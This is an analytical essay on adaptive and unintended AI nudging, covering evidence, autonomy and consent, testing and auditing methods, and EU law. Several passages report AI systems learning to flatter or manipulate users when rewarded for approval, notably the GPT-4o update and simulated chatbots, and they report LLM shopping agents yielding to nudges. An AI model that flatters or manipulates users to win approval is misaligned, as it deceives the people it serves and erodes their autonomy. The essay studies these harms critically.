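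Real users have since described similar experiences in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), reporting that their AI companions kept asking follow-up questions. One man told his companion that it had made him feel better, and it asked him to describe the feeling in more detail. Friends ask such questions too, so the questions alone are weak evidence that the companions were designed to keep people talking.

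### Can anyone establish intent?

Nobody can establish intent from a system's output alone. The same clingy goodbye from a chatbot could come from an instruction, an A/B test or an imitation of human speech. Investigators need records of what developers asked for, noticed and decided to keep. A company's account is more credible when it admits something embarrassing, as OpenAI did when it disclosed its testers' warnings, than when it says that nobody meant any harm.

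General knowledge of a risk also matters, but less than knowledge of a particular fault. Years before the update, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed that people with fragile mental health were trusting the company's technology. When she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *New York Times* that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that the risk surprised it, but doesn't show that anyone expected the particular mixture of rewards used in April 2025 to produce flattery.

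Courts have begun to examine how social media companies design their services. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the verdict held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. The judge let the $6 million verdict stand in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

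The verdict is evidence that heavy use wasn't just an accident, though a company can be liable for a harmful design without having wanted the harm. It is weaker evidence about how any particular nudge arose, because a verdict on a whole service doesn't show whether a person or an algorithm came up with each feature.

| Evidence | Did the system influence people? | Did optimisation cause it? | Was it unintended? |
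|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter audit, by Milli and colleagues | Yes, in the moment | Probably in part | Unknown |
| X feed experiment, by Gauthier and colleagues | Yes, on some political views | Ranking did, but perhaps not the pursuit of engagement | Unknown |
| Re-ranked feeds, by Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues | Yes, slightly | No, researchers chose the changes | No |
| Simulated feedback, by Williams and colleagues | Not tested on people | Yes | Nobody requested it, but the researchers expected it |
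| GPT-4o update, by OpenAI and Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Probably | Probably | Yes in training, less clearly at release |
| Companion apps, by De Freitas and colleagues | Yes, briefly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Los Angeles verdict, reported by MediaPost | Yes, the jury found harm | Unknown | Doubtful |

The GPT-4o update is the only case here with reasonable support for all three claims. The simulated experiments make it more convincing because they had shown, before the update, that training on users' approval can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI then used users' approval as a reward, and the resulting model flattered people. The flattery was probably an accident when it first appeared in training, but OpenAI released the update because it trusted its A/B test over its own testers.

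## Does adaptive nudging respect people's own goals and choices?

Adaptive nudging can respect people's goals and choices if they set the goals themselves and can easily change them or refuse the nudges. It is less likely to do so when the system infers their goals from their behaviour, because that behaviour is partly a response to the system's own nudges. Supporters argue that personalised nudges can avoid the harm that giving everyone the same nudge does to people it doesn't suit. Critics reply that people rarely give meaningful consent to personalised nudges, and that these nudges may change the preferences they are meant to serve.

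### Sparing people the wrong nudge

Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal* describes research by Linda Thunström and colleagues on a nudge to spend less. The nudge helped spendthrifts, who spend too freely, but it also led "tightwads", who were already too reluctant to spend, to spend less.

Suppose half of an app's users spend $100 a month more than they would like, the other half spend $60 less than they would like, and a warning cuts everyone's spending by $40. The overspenders are now $60 from their ideal instead of $100, but the underspenders are $100 from theirs instead of $60, so the average gap is still $80. If the app warned only the overspenders, the average gap would fall to $60. If the app classified 70% of each group correctly, the gap would be $72.

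Marketers have personalised coupons and advertisements for decades. Thunström suggests that public policies might be next, with each person's nudge depending on its effect on their welfare. This could matter for pensions, where a high default contribution may leave low-paid workers short of money they need now, and some will stay in the plan only because they never read the form. But excluding all low-paid workers would harm those who most need a pension, so personalising by broad group can also go wrong.

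Mills, Costa and Sunstein (2023), in *AI, Behavioural Science, and Consumer Welfare*, argue that AI could address two common criticisms of nudges, that they have little effect and that they ignore differences between people. They cite a trial in which children read more when an algorithm matched recommendations to their abilities and tastes. They also warn that companies could use the same methods to find and exploit each customer's biases. In their view, a possible benefit doesn't justify assuming that people consent to data collection, and an ordinary nudge may be the better choice if it works well enough without personal data.

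*AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* connects personalisation to "means paternalism", in which a choice architect influences how people pursue their goals but leaves the goals to them. A navigation app does this when it picks the route to a destination the driver has entered. The paper also warns that governments can't simply copy businesses' success with AI nudges, because government nudges are likely to be less effective and their consequences may be graver. Pensions illustrate both problems. A video site gets feedback on a recommendation within seconds, and a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes. A pension agency may not find out for 30 years whether it chose the right contribution rate, and by then it is too late for the saver to change it.

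Refusing all such help would also have drawbacks. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* describes a dilemma between agency (the ability to act effectively) and autonomy. People who face more complicated choices than they can handle lose agency. If they let software frame every choice, they may lose autonomy by following priorities that aren't their own, which the paper calls "autocomplete for life".

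### Does anyone really consent?

Yeung doubts that users meaningfully agree to personalisation when they accept a company's terms of service. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person comes across online would take 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks. A notice short enough to read leaves out details that people need to decide. The company may not know those details itself. When Facebook's users accepted its terms, the company had probably not yet thought of its experiment on their moods, so it couldn't have told them.

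Yeung also argues that people who consent to the use of their data have not consented to deception. She imagines Facebook notifying users that its feed encourages them to favour the company's preferred election candidates. Users who read this notice and stayed might have waived their right not to be deceived. A notice that the feed serves Facebook's commercial success would be too vague to establish such a waiver.

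"Deception" is too strong a word for many nudges. A text about tomorrow's doctor's appointment creates no false belief, even if an algorithm picked the time to send it. Yeung's argument is stronger against nudges that work only because people aren't thinking, and against feeds that leave out relevant information with no notice to users.

A related objection concerns decisional privacy, which is freedom from unwanted interference in one's choices. This differs from informational privacy, which is control over who can access one's personal information. A runner may be happy for a fitness app to record poor sleep, but object if the app uses that record to pick the best night to sell them a sleep course. Adaptive nudging tends to reduce both kinds of privacy, because the app needs data to interfere effectively and collects more each time the user responds.

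Sunstein defends nudging against general objections by arguing that choice architecture is inevitable. For example, the wording of a question may favour one answer even when everyone has to answer it. *The Philosophic Turn* argues that a choice can have a framework without an architect, just as an old city can have a layout that nobody planned. Even if Sunstein is right, his argument doesn't justify adaptive nudging. A feed has to show posts in some order, but it doesn't have to record what each user ignores and use that to choose the next nudge.

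### Influence that people stop noticing

Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, worries that people stop noticing the technology they use every day. Just as someone hammering a nail thinks about the nail rather than the hammer, regular users of an app pay attention to its messages rather than to how it selects them.

One of Susser's examples is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When a user walked less than usual, the app showed a graph of the drop beside a list of ten healthy work habits, one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

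Susser defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Its basic harm is to autonomy, because people act for reasons they don't understand and so can't endorse. It often reduces their welfare too, since people who can't act on their own reasons are less able to protect their interests. Susser leaves open whether hidden influence is wrong when it benefits the person.

People can fail to notice an influence without being manipulated. A driver may stop thinking about how a navigation app picks its routes, but the app still takes the driver to the right place. The Garmin user wanted health advice and got a sales pitch that looked like health advice. The pitch was wrong because its purpose was concealed, though Susser is right that habit makes a concealed purpose harder to spot.

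### Children

Because many of a child's preferences are still forming, Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*, judge the nudging of children by a historical account of autonomy. On this account, a choice is fully a person's own only if the values and desires behind it also developed without illegitimate interference. For example, someone who grew up in an isolated cult may choose to stay, but the choice isn't autonomous if they have never encountered another way of life. So nudging a child may affect both the immediate choice and the values behind choices made decades later.

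Parents and teachers also shape what children want. Smith and de Villiers-Botha accept interference when there is a good reason for it and it comes from people society has entrusted with that role and can hold accountable. A company that adjusts a child's feed to increase viewing time meets neither condition. Smith and de Villiers-Botha would allow hypernudging of children only where the benefit is clear and significant, for example to encourage a depressed child to talk to their parents.

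This exception is hard to apply, because an app would have to monitor every child's mood to find those who are depressed. The reading recommender that Mills and colleagues cite is also a difficult case. More reading is probably good for children, but the algorithm influences which books they grow to love.

### Telling a preference from a bias

Behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulses shows. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who doesn't want to be offered drinks but might still click on an advertisement for whisky.

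Sometimes an independent standard shows that a pattern is a bias. Mills and colleagues describe research that used AI to find that judges relied heavily on defendants' mugshots. This is clearly a bias, because a defendant's face shouldn't decide the case. But no comparable standard exists for how many videos a person should want to watch.

The problem is harder still when a system's own nudges change what people want. According to the essay on the AI Act, it is then difficult to tell whether the system is learning a preference or nudging people towards it.

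### A savings app that learns when a user gives in

Imagine an app that asks its user once a day whether to move $20 into savings. Over 60 days, it asks at noon on 30 randomly chosen days and at 11 p.m. on the other 30.

| Result | Noon | 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Requests accepted, out of 30 | 3 | 12 |
| Money moved | $60 | $240 |
| Transfers the user reverses the next morning | 0 | 9 |
| Money left in savings | $60 | $60 |

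An algorithm that optimized only for the money moved would always ask at 11 p.m. Because the app picked the times at random, the difference is probably a real effect of timing. But the experiment doesn't show why the user says yes at night. The user may be too busy at noon to think about saving, in which case the later request corrects a mistake. Or the user may be tired and tap "yes" to clear the screen, in which case the later request exploits their tiredness. Both explanations fit the 12 acceptances, and both would still fit a year of similar data.

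The user reverses nine of the 12 late transfers, which suggests that most were moments of giving in. But this evidence exists only because the app makes reversals easy. If a withdrawal required a form and took two days, the user might reverse only two transfers. The app would then record $200 in lasting savings and appear successful.

Even money that stays in savings may not benefit the user. If the user has credit card debt at 20% interest and a savings account that pays 4%, putting an extra $180 into savings instead of paying down the card costs them about $29 a year.

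Suppose the app asks every night, and the user gradually stops reversing the transfers. After six months, the user says that saving $240 a month feels right, although $60 felt right before. The standard of "as judged by themselves" gives no clear answer here, because the earlier and later judgements disagree and the app caused the change. The later judgement is still some evidence that the higher amount suits the user, because people sometimes discover they can live on less. But a shopping app might win approval in the same way by teaching the same person to enjoy spending an extra $240 a month. Fixed nudges can also change what people want, but an adaptive system can keep trying new messages until the person approves.

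The savings app could avoid much of this problem by asking the user for a goal. In a calm moment, the user might choose to save $150 a month. The app could then use what it has learned about timing to reach that amount, stop there, and ask every few months whether the goal still suits the user. This would be means paternalism, because the algorithm would choose only how to reach the goal. People's stated goals can be unrealistic, as New Year's resolutions often are, but a user can see and correct a stated goal more easily than one an algorithm has inferred.

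Knowing when people give in can also help to protect them. Mills and colleagues imagine a system that detects agitation from a stock trader's mouse clicks and emails, then suggests a break. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes a similar hypothetical system for a person who eats sensibly all day and loses control at 10 p.m., but presents such help as a threat to freedom. That worry is reasonable if the system decides what the person would want when thinking clearly, but much weaker if the person asked at breakfast for help with late-night snacking.

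### Does disclosure solve the problem?

If hidden influence is the problem, choice architects could tell people about their nudges. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that the healthier dishes are in the most prominent places to help customers choose them. She accepts that the sign might remove the manipulation, but expects it to make the nudge less effective.

Experiments on fixed nudges mostly contradict that prediction. *Nudgeability*, a review of the evidence by de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, concludes that the effects of nudges don't depend on whether people know about them. Existing preferences matter more, because people are hard to nudge into something they don't want. A cafeteria or a pension plan can therefore usually be open about its nudges without losing much of their effect.

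This is good news for honest choice architects, but it also means that disclosure does little to protect people. If a nudge works as well with a notice as without one, the notice hasn't helped people resist it, though it still lets them complain, go elsewhere or ask who benefits.

These results may not apply to adaptive nudges, which are harder to disclose. One sign can explain a cafeteria's layout for years. Users would learn almost nothing from a notice that the savings app "personalises reminders". A more specific notice, such as "We are asking now because you are four times as likely to say yes at 11 p.m.", might well change their answer. The PEARL, DIAMANTE and StayWell trials didn't test this, because they varied how an algorithm or a rule chose the messages, not what participants knew about the choice. A test would have to give some users of the same adaptive system a specific explanation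 and others a vague one or none.

### Who is responsible when nobody chose the nudge?

Nobody at the savings company decided to approach this particular user at 11 p.m. Some philosophers think that such cases leave a "responsibility gap", a term that Mills and Sætra trace to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. The argument is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control. The makers of a learning system often can't foresee what it will do, partly because it learns by making errors. Nobody is responsible for the outcome if the makers aren't and the system itself can't be.

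Mills and Sætra reject this conclusion, as they do for AI-arranged restaurant menus, because people still set the system's goal and limits. They describe the system's complexity as a veil that hides those people. At the savings company, people chose deposits as the target, allowed late-night requests and decided how hard transfers would be to reverse.

This answer is convincing for foreseeable kinds of harm. A dog owner can't predict when a dog will bite, but is still responsible for letting an aggressive one off its lead. Similarly, a company that rewards an algorithm for deposits can expect it to find moments when people are easy to persuade. Blame is harder to assign for a harm that no careful designer would have foreseen, but the company still has a duty to look for such harms and stop any it finds.

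Susser points out that designers, programmers, managers and testers all contribute to an app, so no single person may feel responsible for its effects. He adds that this doesn't excuse the team. A company should therefore decide in advance who has to answer for the system's nudges.

Mills and Sætra suggest that choice architects ask themselves whether they could predict and explain how the system would nudge a randomly chosen person, and whether that person could really choose differently. With a complex algorithm, the answer to the first question may be no. A savings company could still tell its users what target and limits it set for the algorithm, and whether it had checked how many people reversed their transfers the next morning.

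## How can adaptive nudging be tested and kept within limits?

Operators can test adaptive nudging by continuing to randomise nudges after launch, and by comparing users who get adaptive nudges with a permanent group who get a fixed nudge or none. They can also limit which nudges a system uses and how often, though this usually makes nudging somewhat less effective. Outside auditors can check whether a company takes these steps, but if they rely on documents, they would probably miss a nudge that nobody designed. Users can protect themselves with settings or AI assistants, but the assistants are easy to nudge too.

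A city needs to test a letter only once before launch, because it then sends everyone the letter it tested. An adaptive system keeps changing after its trial, so testing has to continue for as long as the system learns.

### Randomising every decision

In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise each person every time the system could send a nudge, instead of assigning them to a group once as in an ordinary trial. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) proposed this design for health apps, which may have hundreds or thousands of such moments per person.

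*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this kind of trial with the 42-day HeartSteps study. Five times a day, the app sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to stretch or move briefly with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. It sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving, was already walking or had paused the suggestions. With 37 participants, the trial had 37 × 42 × 5 = 7,770 possible decisions. Researchers could compare the same person's behaviour with and without a suggestion many times, so they needed far fewer people than in an ordinary trial.

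On average, a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half-hour by about 14%, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 31%. But the estimated effect fell from 66% on the first day to 16% after 20 days, and on the same trend it would reach zero after about four weeks. A company that relied on a one-week trial would have found an average effect of about 57% and greatly overestimated the effect over a longer period.

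The result also depends on how often the system has been sending nudges. Qian and colleagues point out that a suggestion may do much less for someone who has been getting four a day than for someone who gets one every other day. If the policy starts sending more, the old estimates no longer apply. The measured outcome is also usually short-term. Someone who takes a walk after a suggestion may walk less that evening, which a half-hour step count would miss.

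Randomising single decisions also can't show whether one whole policy is better than another. BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery, had two algorithms for setting daily step goals. To compare them, researchers assigned each person to one algorithm for the full 120 days. A company that wants to test a learning policy against a fixed one should likewise randomise people rather than single decisions.

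Qian and colleagues suggest running micro-randomised trials inside products after launch, much as the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, includes experimental questions in every exam. The algorithm for ADAPT, the planned trial of activity suggestions, already allows for this, because Liu and colleagues designed it to keep the probabilities of sending and not sending a suggestion at 10% or more. If sending is clearly better and adds 100 steps, withholding the suggestion 10% of the time loses an average of 10 steps per decision. Continued randomisation also means that participants remain experimental subjects for as long as they use the app.

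### A permanent comparison group

An operator also needs to know what people would have done without the system. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a health app that sent daily personalised nudges to 84,764 randomly chosen users for 12 weeks. These users took 6.17% more steps than a comparison group that got none. Participants who opened at least three nudges averaged 4,445 steps a day, while those who opened none averaged 2,491. Much of that 78% gap probably exists because active, enthusiastic users open more messages, but a company without a comparison group might attribute all of it to the nudges.

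Testers can measure an adaptive system's total effect by comparing it with a group that gets no nudges, and can see whether adapting adds enough to justify the extra data collection by comparing it with a group that gets the best fixed nudge. Google's PEARL trial had a no-nudge group and a fixed-rule group, but it ran for only 60 days.

An app with a million users could keep 10,000 of them on a fixed nudge for comparison and give up only 1% of the possible gain from adaptive nudging. Based on the variation in PEARL, the app could then measure the adaptive system's lead to within about 50 steps a day, with 95% confidence. PEARL estimated that lead at 135 steps a day in the second month.

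The comparison group has to keep the same people, because a feed's influence can last after someone stops using it, for example through the accounts that X's ranking led people to follow. If a company picked a new group every month, it would be studying people its feed had already influenced. It should instead add a share of its new users to the group as they join.

People may also leave a comparison group because they are getting nothing. In PEARL, 13.5% of the no-nudge group withdrew, compared with 10.6% of everyone else. Lee and colleagues think the lack of messages probably revealed to participants which group they were in. Giving the comparison group fixed nudges partly avoids this problem. On a social network, the comparison group would still see posts from friends whose feeds are adaptive, which could hide some of the system's effect.

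### Logs and unrewarded outcomes

A comparison group can show that a system is changing behaviour, but not which nudges are responsible. For that, the operator needs a log of every decision, including:

- the information the policy had about the person and the situation
- the available nudges and the probability of choosing each one
- the version of the policy in use
- what the system sent, and whether the person saw it.

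*Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) describes how the HeartSteps researchers recorded delivery and context at every decision point. Delivery data matter because people in the pilot missed about one suggestion a day while their phones were in a bag or coat pocket. Analysts also need to know the probability of sending each suggestion so they can correct for the way an algorithm's early results affect its later choices.

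Staff can also rerun a saved copy of the policy with one input changed, such as the time of day, to see whether the system would have picked a different nudge. This explains the system's choice but not the person's response. For example, the savings app's log could show why the app asked at 11 p.m. but not why the user said yes.

The operator should therefore also track outcomes that the system is not rewarded for improving. A savings app could count reversed transfers, and a search site could ask people whether they knew they were clicking on an ad. ADAPT estimates how useful participants find the app from signs such as whether they open its pages, wear their trackers and complete surveys.

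At least one of these outcomes should never be part of the reward. If an exercise app were rewarded for good sleep scores, it might learn to ask about sleep on Sunday mornings, when people have slept longest. The scores would then rise even if nobody slept better.

A few people can be seriously harmed even when the average barely changes. If late messages make 2% of users lose an hour of sleep, average sleep falls by only 1.2 minutes. Testers can learn more by comparing how many people in the nudged group and the comparison group lost a lot of sleep.

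### Limits and what they cost

An operator can restrict the system to an approved list of nudges. PEARL's algorithm had only 155 messages and still beat the fixed rule in the first month, so adapting can help even with a limited list. But a list rules out messages that a language model writes for one person, which participants in Hofer and colleagues' comparison rated as more helpful than templates, although ratings don't show that people exercised more. A person could check each generated message before it goes out, as a researcher did for the Beijing students, but this would be expensive with a million users. A list also doesn't control the order or number of messages, so the system could still nag someone with forty reminders that are each acceptable.

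A cap on frequency, such as ADAPT's limit of 12 suggestions a week, reduces effectiveness only if the extra messages would have helped. In the DIAMANTE trial, for example, the adaptive group got more messages than the random group, and a cap might have removed some of its gain. If extra messages annoy people so much that they walk less overall, a cap increases walking.

A rule that stops nudging after a refusal seems to reduce the number of people persuaded much more. In the earlier example, where 50 weak nudges persuaded about half of the people, stopping after one refusal would lower the total to 1.4%, and stopping after three would lower it to 4.1%. But many of the people no longer counted would have given in without changing their minds, so the target metric exaggerates the loss.

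A rule for when to stop nudging has to distinguish refusing a nudge from ignoring it. A student who misses a text about a financial-aid deadline would probably want another. Stopping is more reasonable after an explicit "no", and the stop should apply to the request itself so that the system can't repeat it in different words. HeartSteps gave participants a weaker option, a pause of up to eight hours.

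In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a penalty for shifting preferences reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by almost a third. To use such a penalty on real people, a company has to estimate how their tastes would have developed without its system, and a permanent comparison group could provide that estimate. The penalty would be a mistake in ADAPT, which aims to make people feel better about exercise, a preference shift they may well want. A sensible penalty would exempt changes that people have asked for.

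### Ganapini and Panai's audit

Companies have little reason to adopt limits that reduce their target metrics, so an outside check could help. In *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, Ganapini and Panai propose 20 groups of questions for an independent auditor. They intend the audit to go beyond legal compliance.

*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* treats AI nudging as one of several risk factors, along with a complex system, an open environment that the company can't fully monitor, slow detection of problems, and an audience with limited understanding or self-control. In a summary of the paper, Ganapini explains that several low risks can combine into a high one. A recommender that picks from a reviewed film catalogue for adults may be fairly safe, but the same algorithm is riskier if anyone can upload videos and many viewers are 12.

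In the social media case, a feed adapts to a girl's interests and shows her influencers who promote a stereotyped version of femininity, and she may conclude that she should be like them. No single post has to break a rule, and the platform may be slow to notice the problem because her feed is unlike anyone else's. Ganapini and Panai suggest prompts to take a break, alerts to parents when AI nudges are in use, and a media-literacy course for children who open an account.

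In the video game case, dark patterns get players to spend more time or money, or to recruit their friends. Ganapini and Panai cite a 19-year-old who spent $17,000 on in-game purchases. They recommend a pause function, healthy default settings and spending limits. A spending limit is probably the strongest of these because it works whichever nudge the game uses, whereas an alert about nudging works only if the company knows it is nudging.

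The audit aims for "moral inertia", meaning that the system stays ethically neutral. On Pondering AI, Ganapini says that a screen-time warning moves a system towards inertia by limiting harm, even if it still does nothing good. Aiming for neutrality lets auditors avoid choosing between ethical theories, but it sets a low standard, since the child has already spent the time when the warning appears. It is also unclear what counts as neutral for a feed that has to show posts in some order.

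Several of the audit's questions are about nudges that nobody designed. They cover whether developers can recognise nudges, whether the system creates new ones for individual children, and whether anyone has looked for unintentional ones. Others cover how the company detects problems it didn't predict, and whether it monitors subgroups and outliers. These are the right questions, but the evidence for most answers is a manual, a risk assessment or another internal document. Some questions require testing the product, mainly to check features such as age verification and notices to users.

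The search site with the shrinking "Sponsored" label could pass such an audit. Its designers might not list the label as a nudge, because they shrank it to make the page tidier. Monitoring for outliers wouldn't flag the label, because it affects people across the whole site and total clicks rise only slightly. OpenAI used expert testers and an A/B test before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so having procedures doesn't guarantee that a company will act on the results.

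The audit would therefore catch companies that never look for unintended nudges, but it could easily miss a nudge at a company that looks in the wrong place. To find the shrunken label, an auditor would have to randomly show people either the old or the new version and ask whether they knew they were clicking on an ad. Ganapini and Panai acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in practice, and they don't say how to score a company's answers.

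### Controls for users

Some services let users turn personalisation off, adjust it or set their own goals. These controls help only the people who use them, and few people look at the small print. *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) cites a study of 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies, in which at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for even one second. Changing a setting takes less patience than reading a licence, but most people will probably still end up with the default, as they did in the 401(k) plan. If personalisation is off by default, more people are protected, but some who would benefit will never turn it on.

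Page expects AI to help consumers search for products, understand what they are buying and defend themselves when something goes wrong. One of his examples is a writer who subscribed to the *New York Times* online in 2017 and then found that he could cancel only by phone. He never called, and the payments stopped only when someone stole his credit card and he had to cancel the card. An AI assistant that could make the call would remove this obstacle, and it would only be carrying out a decision the writer had already made.

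### Can AI assistants resist nudges?

An assistant that makes the decision itself is more vulnerable. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 AI agents shop in a simulated online grocery store. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Step-by-step reasoning was off for half of them and set to high for the other half. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories. The researchers varied which product they nudged agents towards, so if the nudges had no effect, agents would choose the nudged product half the time.

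| Nudge | Chose the nudged product, no reasoning | Chose the nudged product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label saying the product had the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges worked on all six models, and Halimeh and colleagues report that the nudges affected the agents more than they had affected people in the original experiment. On average, reasoning made agents less likely to accept the default but slightly more likely to follow the customer-satisfaction label. The models differed widely, however. With reasoning, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted the default only 48% of the time, down from 84%, so at least one model could ignore the default almost completely.

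These results don't show that the agents made bad purchases, because their instructions were to choose their "preferred product" and included no budget or tastes to follow. When two cartons of milk are much alike, accepting the one already in the basket is harmless, and customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose between them. A harder test would give the agent a user's requirements and then nudge it towards a product that doesn't meet them. Newer models may also behave differently.

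Sellers may already be adapting to AI shoppers. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) analysed more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They asked GPT-5-mini whether it would select each product, then measured how well another model could predict GPT-5-mini's answer from the listing. After ChatGPT's release, the listings contained 0.143 bits more information about that answer, over 40% of the largest possible increase. One bit answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A study with human participants found little or no change in how useful the listings were to people.

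This measure shows that listings have more influence on an AI's decisions, not that they make it choose a product more often. Frey and Ethayarajh also can't tell whether sellers did this deliberately. A seller may have copied the wording of a successful rival, which would make the change another nudge that nobody designed.

Halimeh and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check each important choice against the user's criteria before acting. They also suggest that websites label defaults and popularity badges in a form software can read, so that assistants can discount them. Checking against the user's criteria is more promising because it doesn't require cooperation from shops that profit from the nudge. But the user has to state some criteria, and the check doesn't protect against the assistant's own influence. An assistant that shortlists three products also shapes the user's choice,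 and if it learns from which shortlists the user accepts, it is doing AI nudging itself.

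## How does the law treat adaptive and unintended nudging?

Most consumer-protection law applies to unintended nudges too, because liability depends on how a nudge affects people. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation is less clear. It covers systems that distort behaviour by accident, but only if they use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques and are likely to cause significant harm. Some newer laws restrict particular designs, such as personalised feeds for children, regardless of intent or effect.

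Each kind of rule requires different evidence. Suppose a subscription app's cancel button has become hard to find after a series of A/B tests. If the law bans hiding the button on purpose, an authority needs evidence of intent, such as staff emails or test records. If the law requires a cancel button on the first screen, the authority only has to open the app. If the law bans practices that mislead people, the authority has to show that customers who want to cancel can't find the button. A company whose algorithm hid the button without instructions from staff could avoid liability only under the ban on hiding it on purpose.

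### The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation

*Article 5* of the EU AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI, and its original bans have applied since February 2025. Paragraph 1(a) covers manipulation. Its conditions are cumulative, as the German regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, so an authority has to establish all of them:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
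2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final Act added the words "or the effect", which extend the ban to unintended distortion. According to Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company doesn't need to have intended the harm for the ban to apply.

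A company could still argue that a technique isn't "purposefully" manipulative if nobody intended its algorithm to manipulate people. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, are broader. They state that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, either from training data that contain manipulation or because people rate manipulative answers highly. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots learned in the second way. The same reasoning should cover a bandit that learns from purchases, but the guidelines don't bind courts, which could read "purposefully" more narrowly.

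Telling people about a technique doesn't necessarily make it legal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on subliminal techniques applies even when people know about a technique but can't resist it. However, most adaptive nudges aren't subliminal. A user can see a notification, just not the reason it arrived at that moment.

The harm threshold excludes far more nudges than the dispute over intent does. A reminder that leads someone to buy an unnecessary phone case changes a decision without causing significant harm. In an early version of the recital, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, significant harm includes sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Under the final recital, harm can accumulate over time, which matters for feeds and shopping apps because each nudge has little effect by itself.

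Paragraph 1(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and requires significant harm. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so the argument about the word "purposefully" doesn't apply. One of the guidelines' examples is a game that analyses a child's behaviour and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. But an algorithm that learns to reach people when they are tired, lonely or drunk exploits a weakness that the paragraph doesn't list.

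No fine under either paragraph seems to have become public by early December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the earlier bans in Article 5 were already in force, and the amendment added two more from 2 December, one on AI systems that create intimate images without consent and one on those that create child sexual abuse material.

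The new bans use a different test for unintended results. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that they apply to a provider if the banned material is the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. A similar test for manipulation would remove the difficulty with "purposefully", since a company that rewards its algorithm for purchases can foresee that it will find users' moments of weakness. Reproducibility would be harder to show. Zhang and colleagues' simulations show that some adaptive algorithms learn different policies each time they run, so a regulator might repeat the training and not get the same nudge.

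### EU consumer and platform law

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers companies' dealings with consumers, online and offline. It bans misleading and aggressive practices, along with any practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort an average consumer's economic behaviour. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a cable company that had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The court held that the directive applied whether or not the error was deliberate, and even though it affected only one customer. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission also says that a dark pattern can be illegal without intent.

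Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing, organising or operating an interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. The word "operating" is useful because an adaptive system can change an interface after its designers have finished. A recital of the Act describes dark patterns as practices that distort choice "either on purpose or in effect".

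Article 25 covers only platforms, and it excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data-protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that companies are unsure which rules apply to them because EU laws describe dark patterns in such different words, including "coerce", "subvert" and "materially distort".

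The EU Digital Services Act's rules on recommender systems concern design and disclosure, so a regulator can enforce them without proving that anyone was manipulated. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

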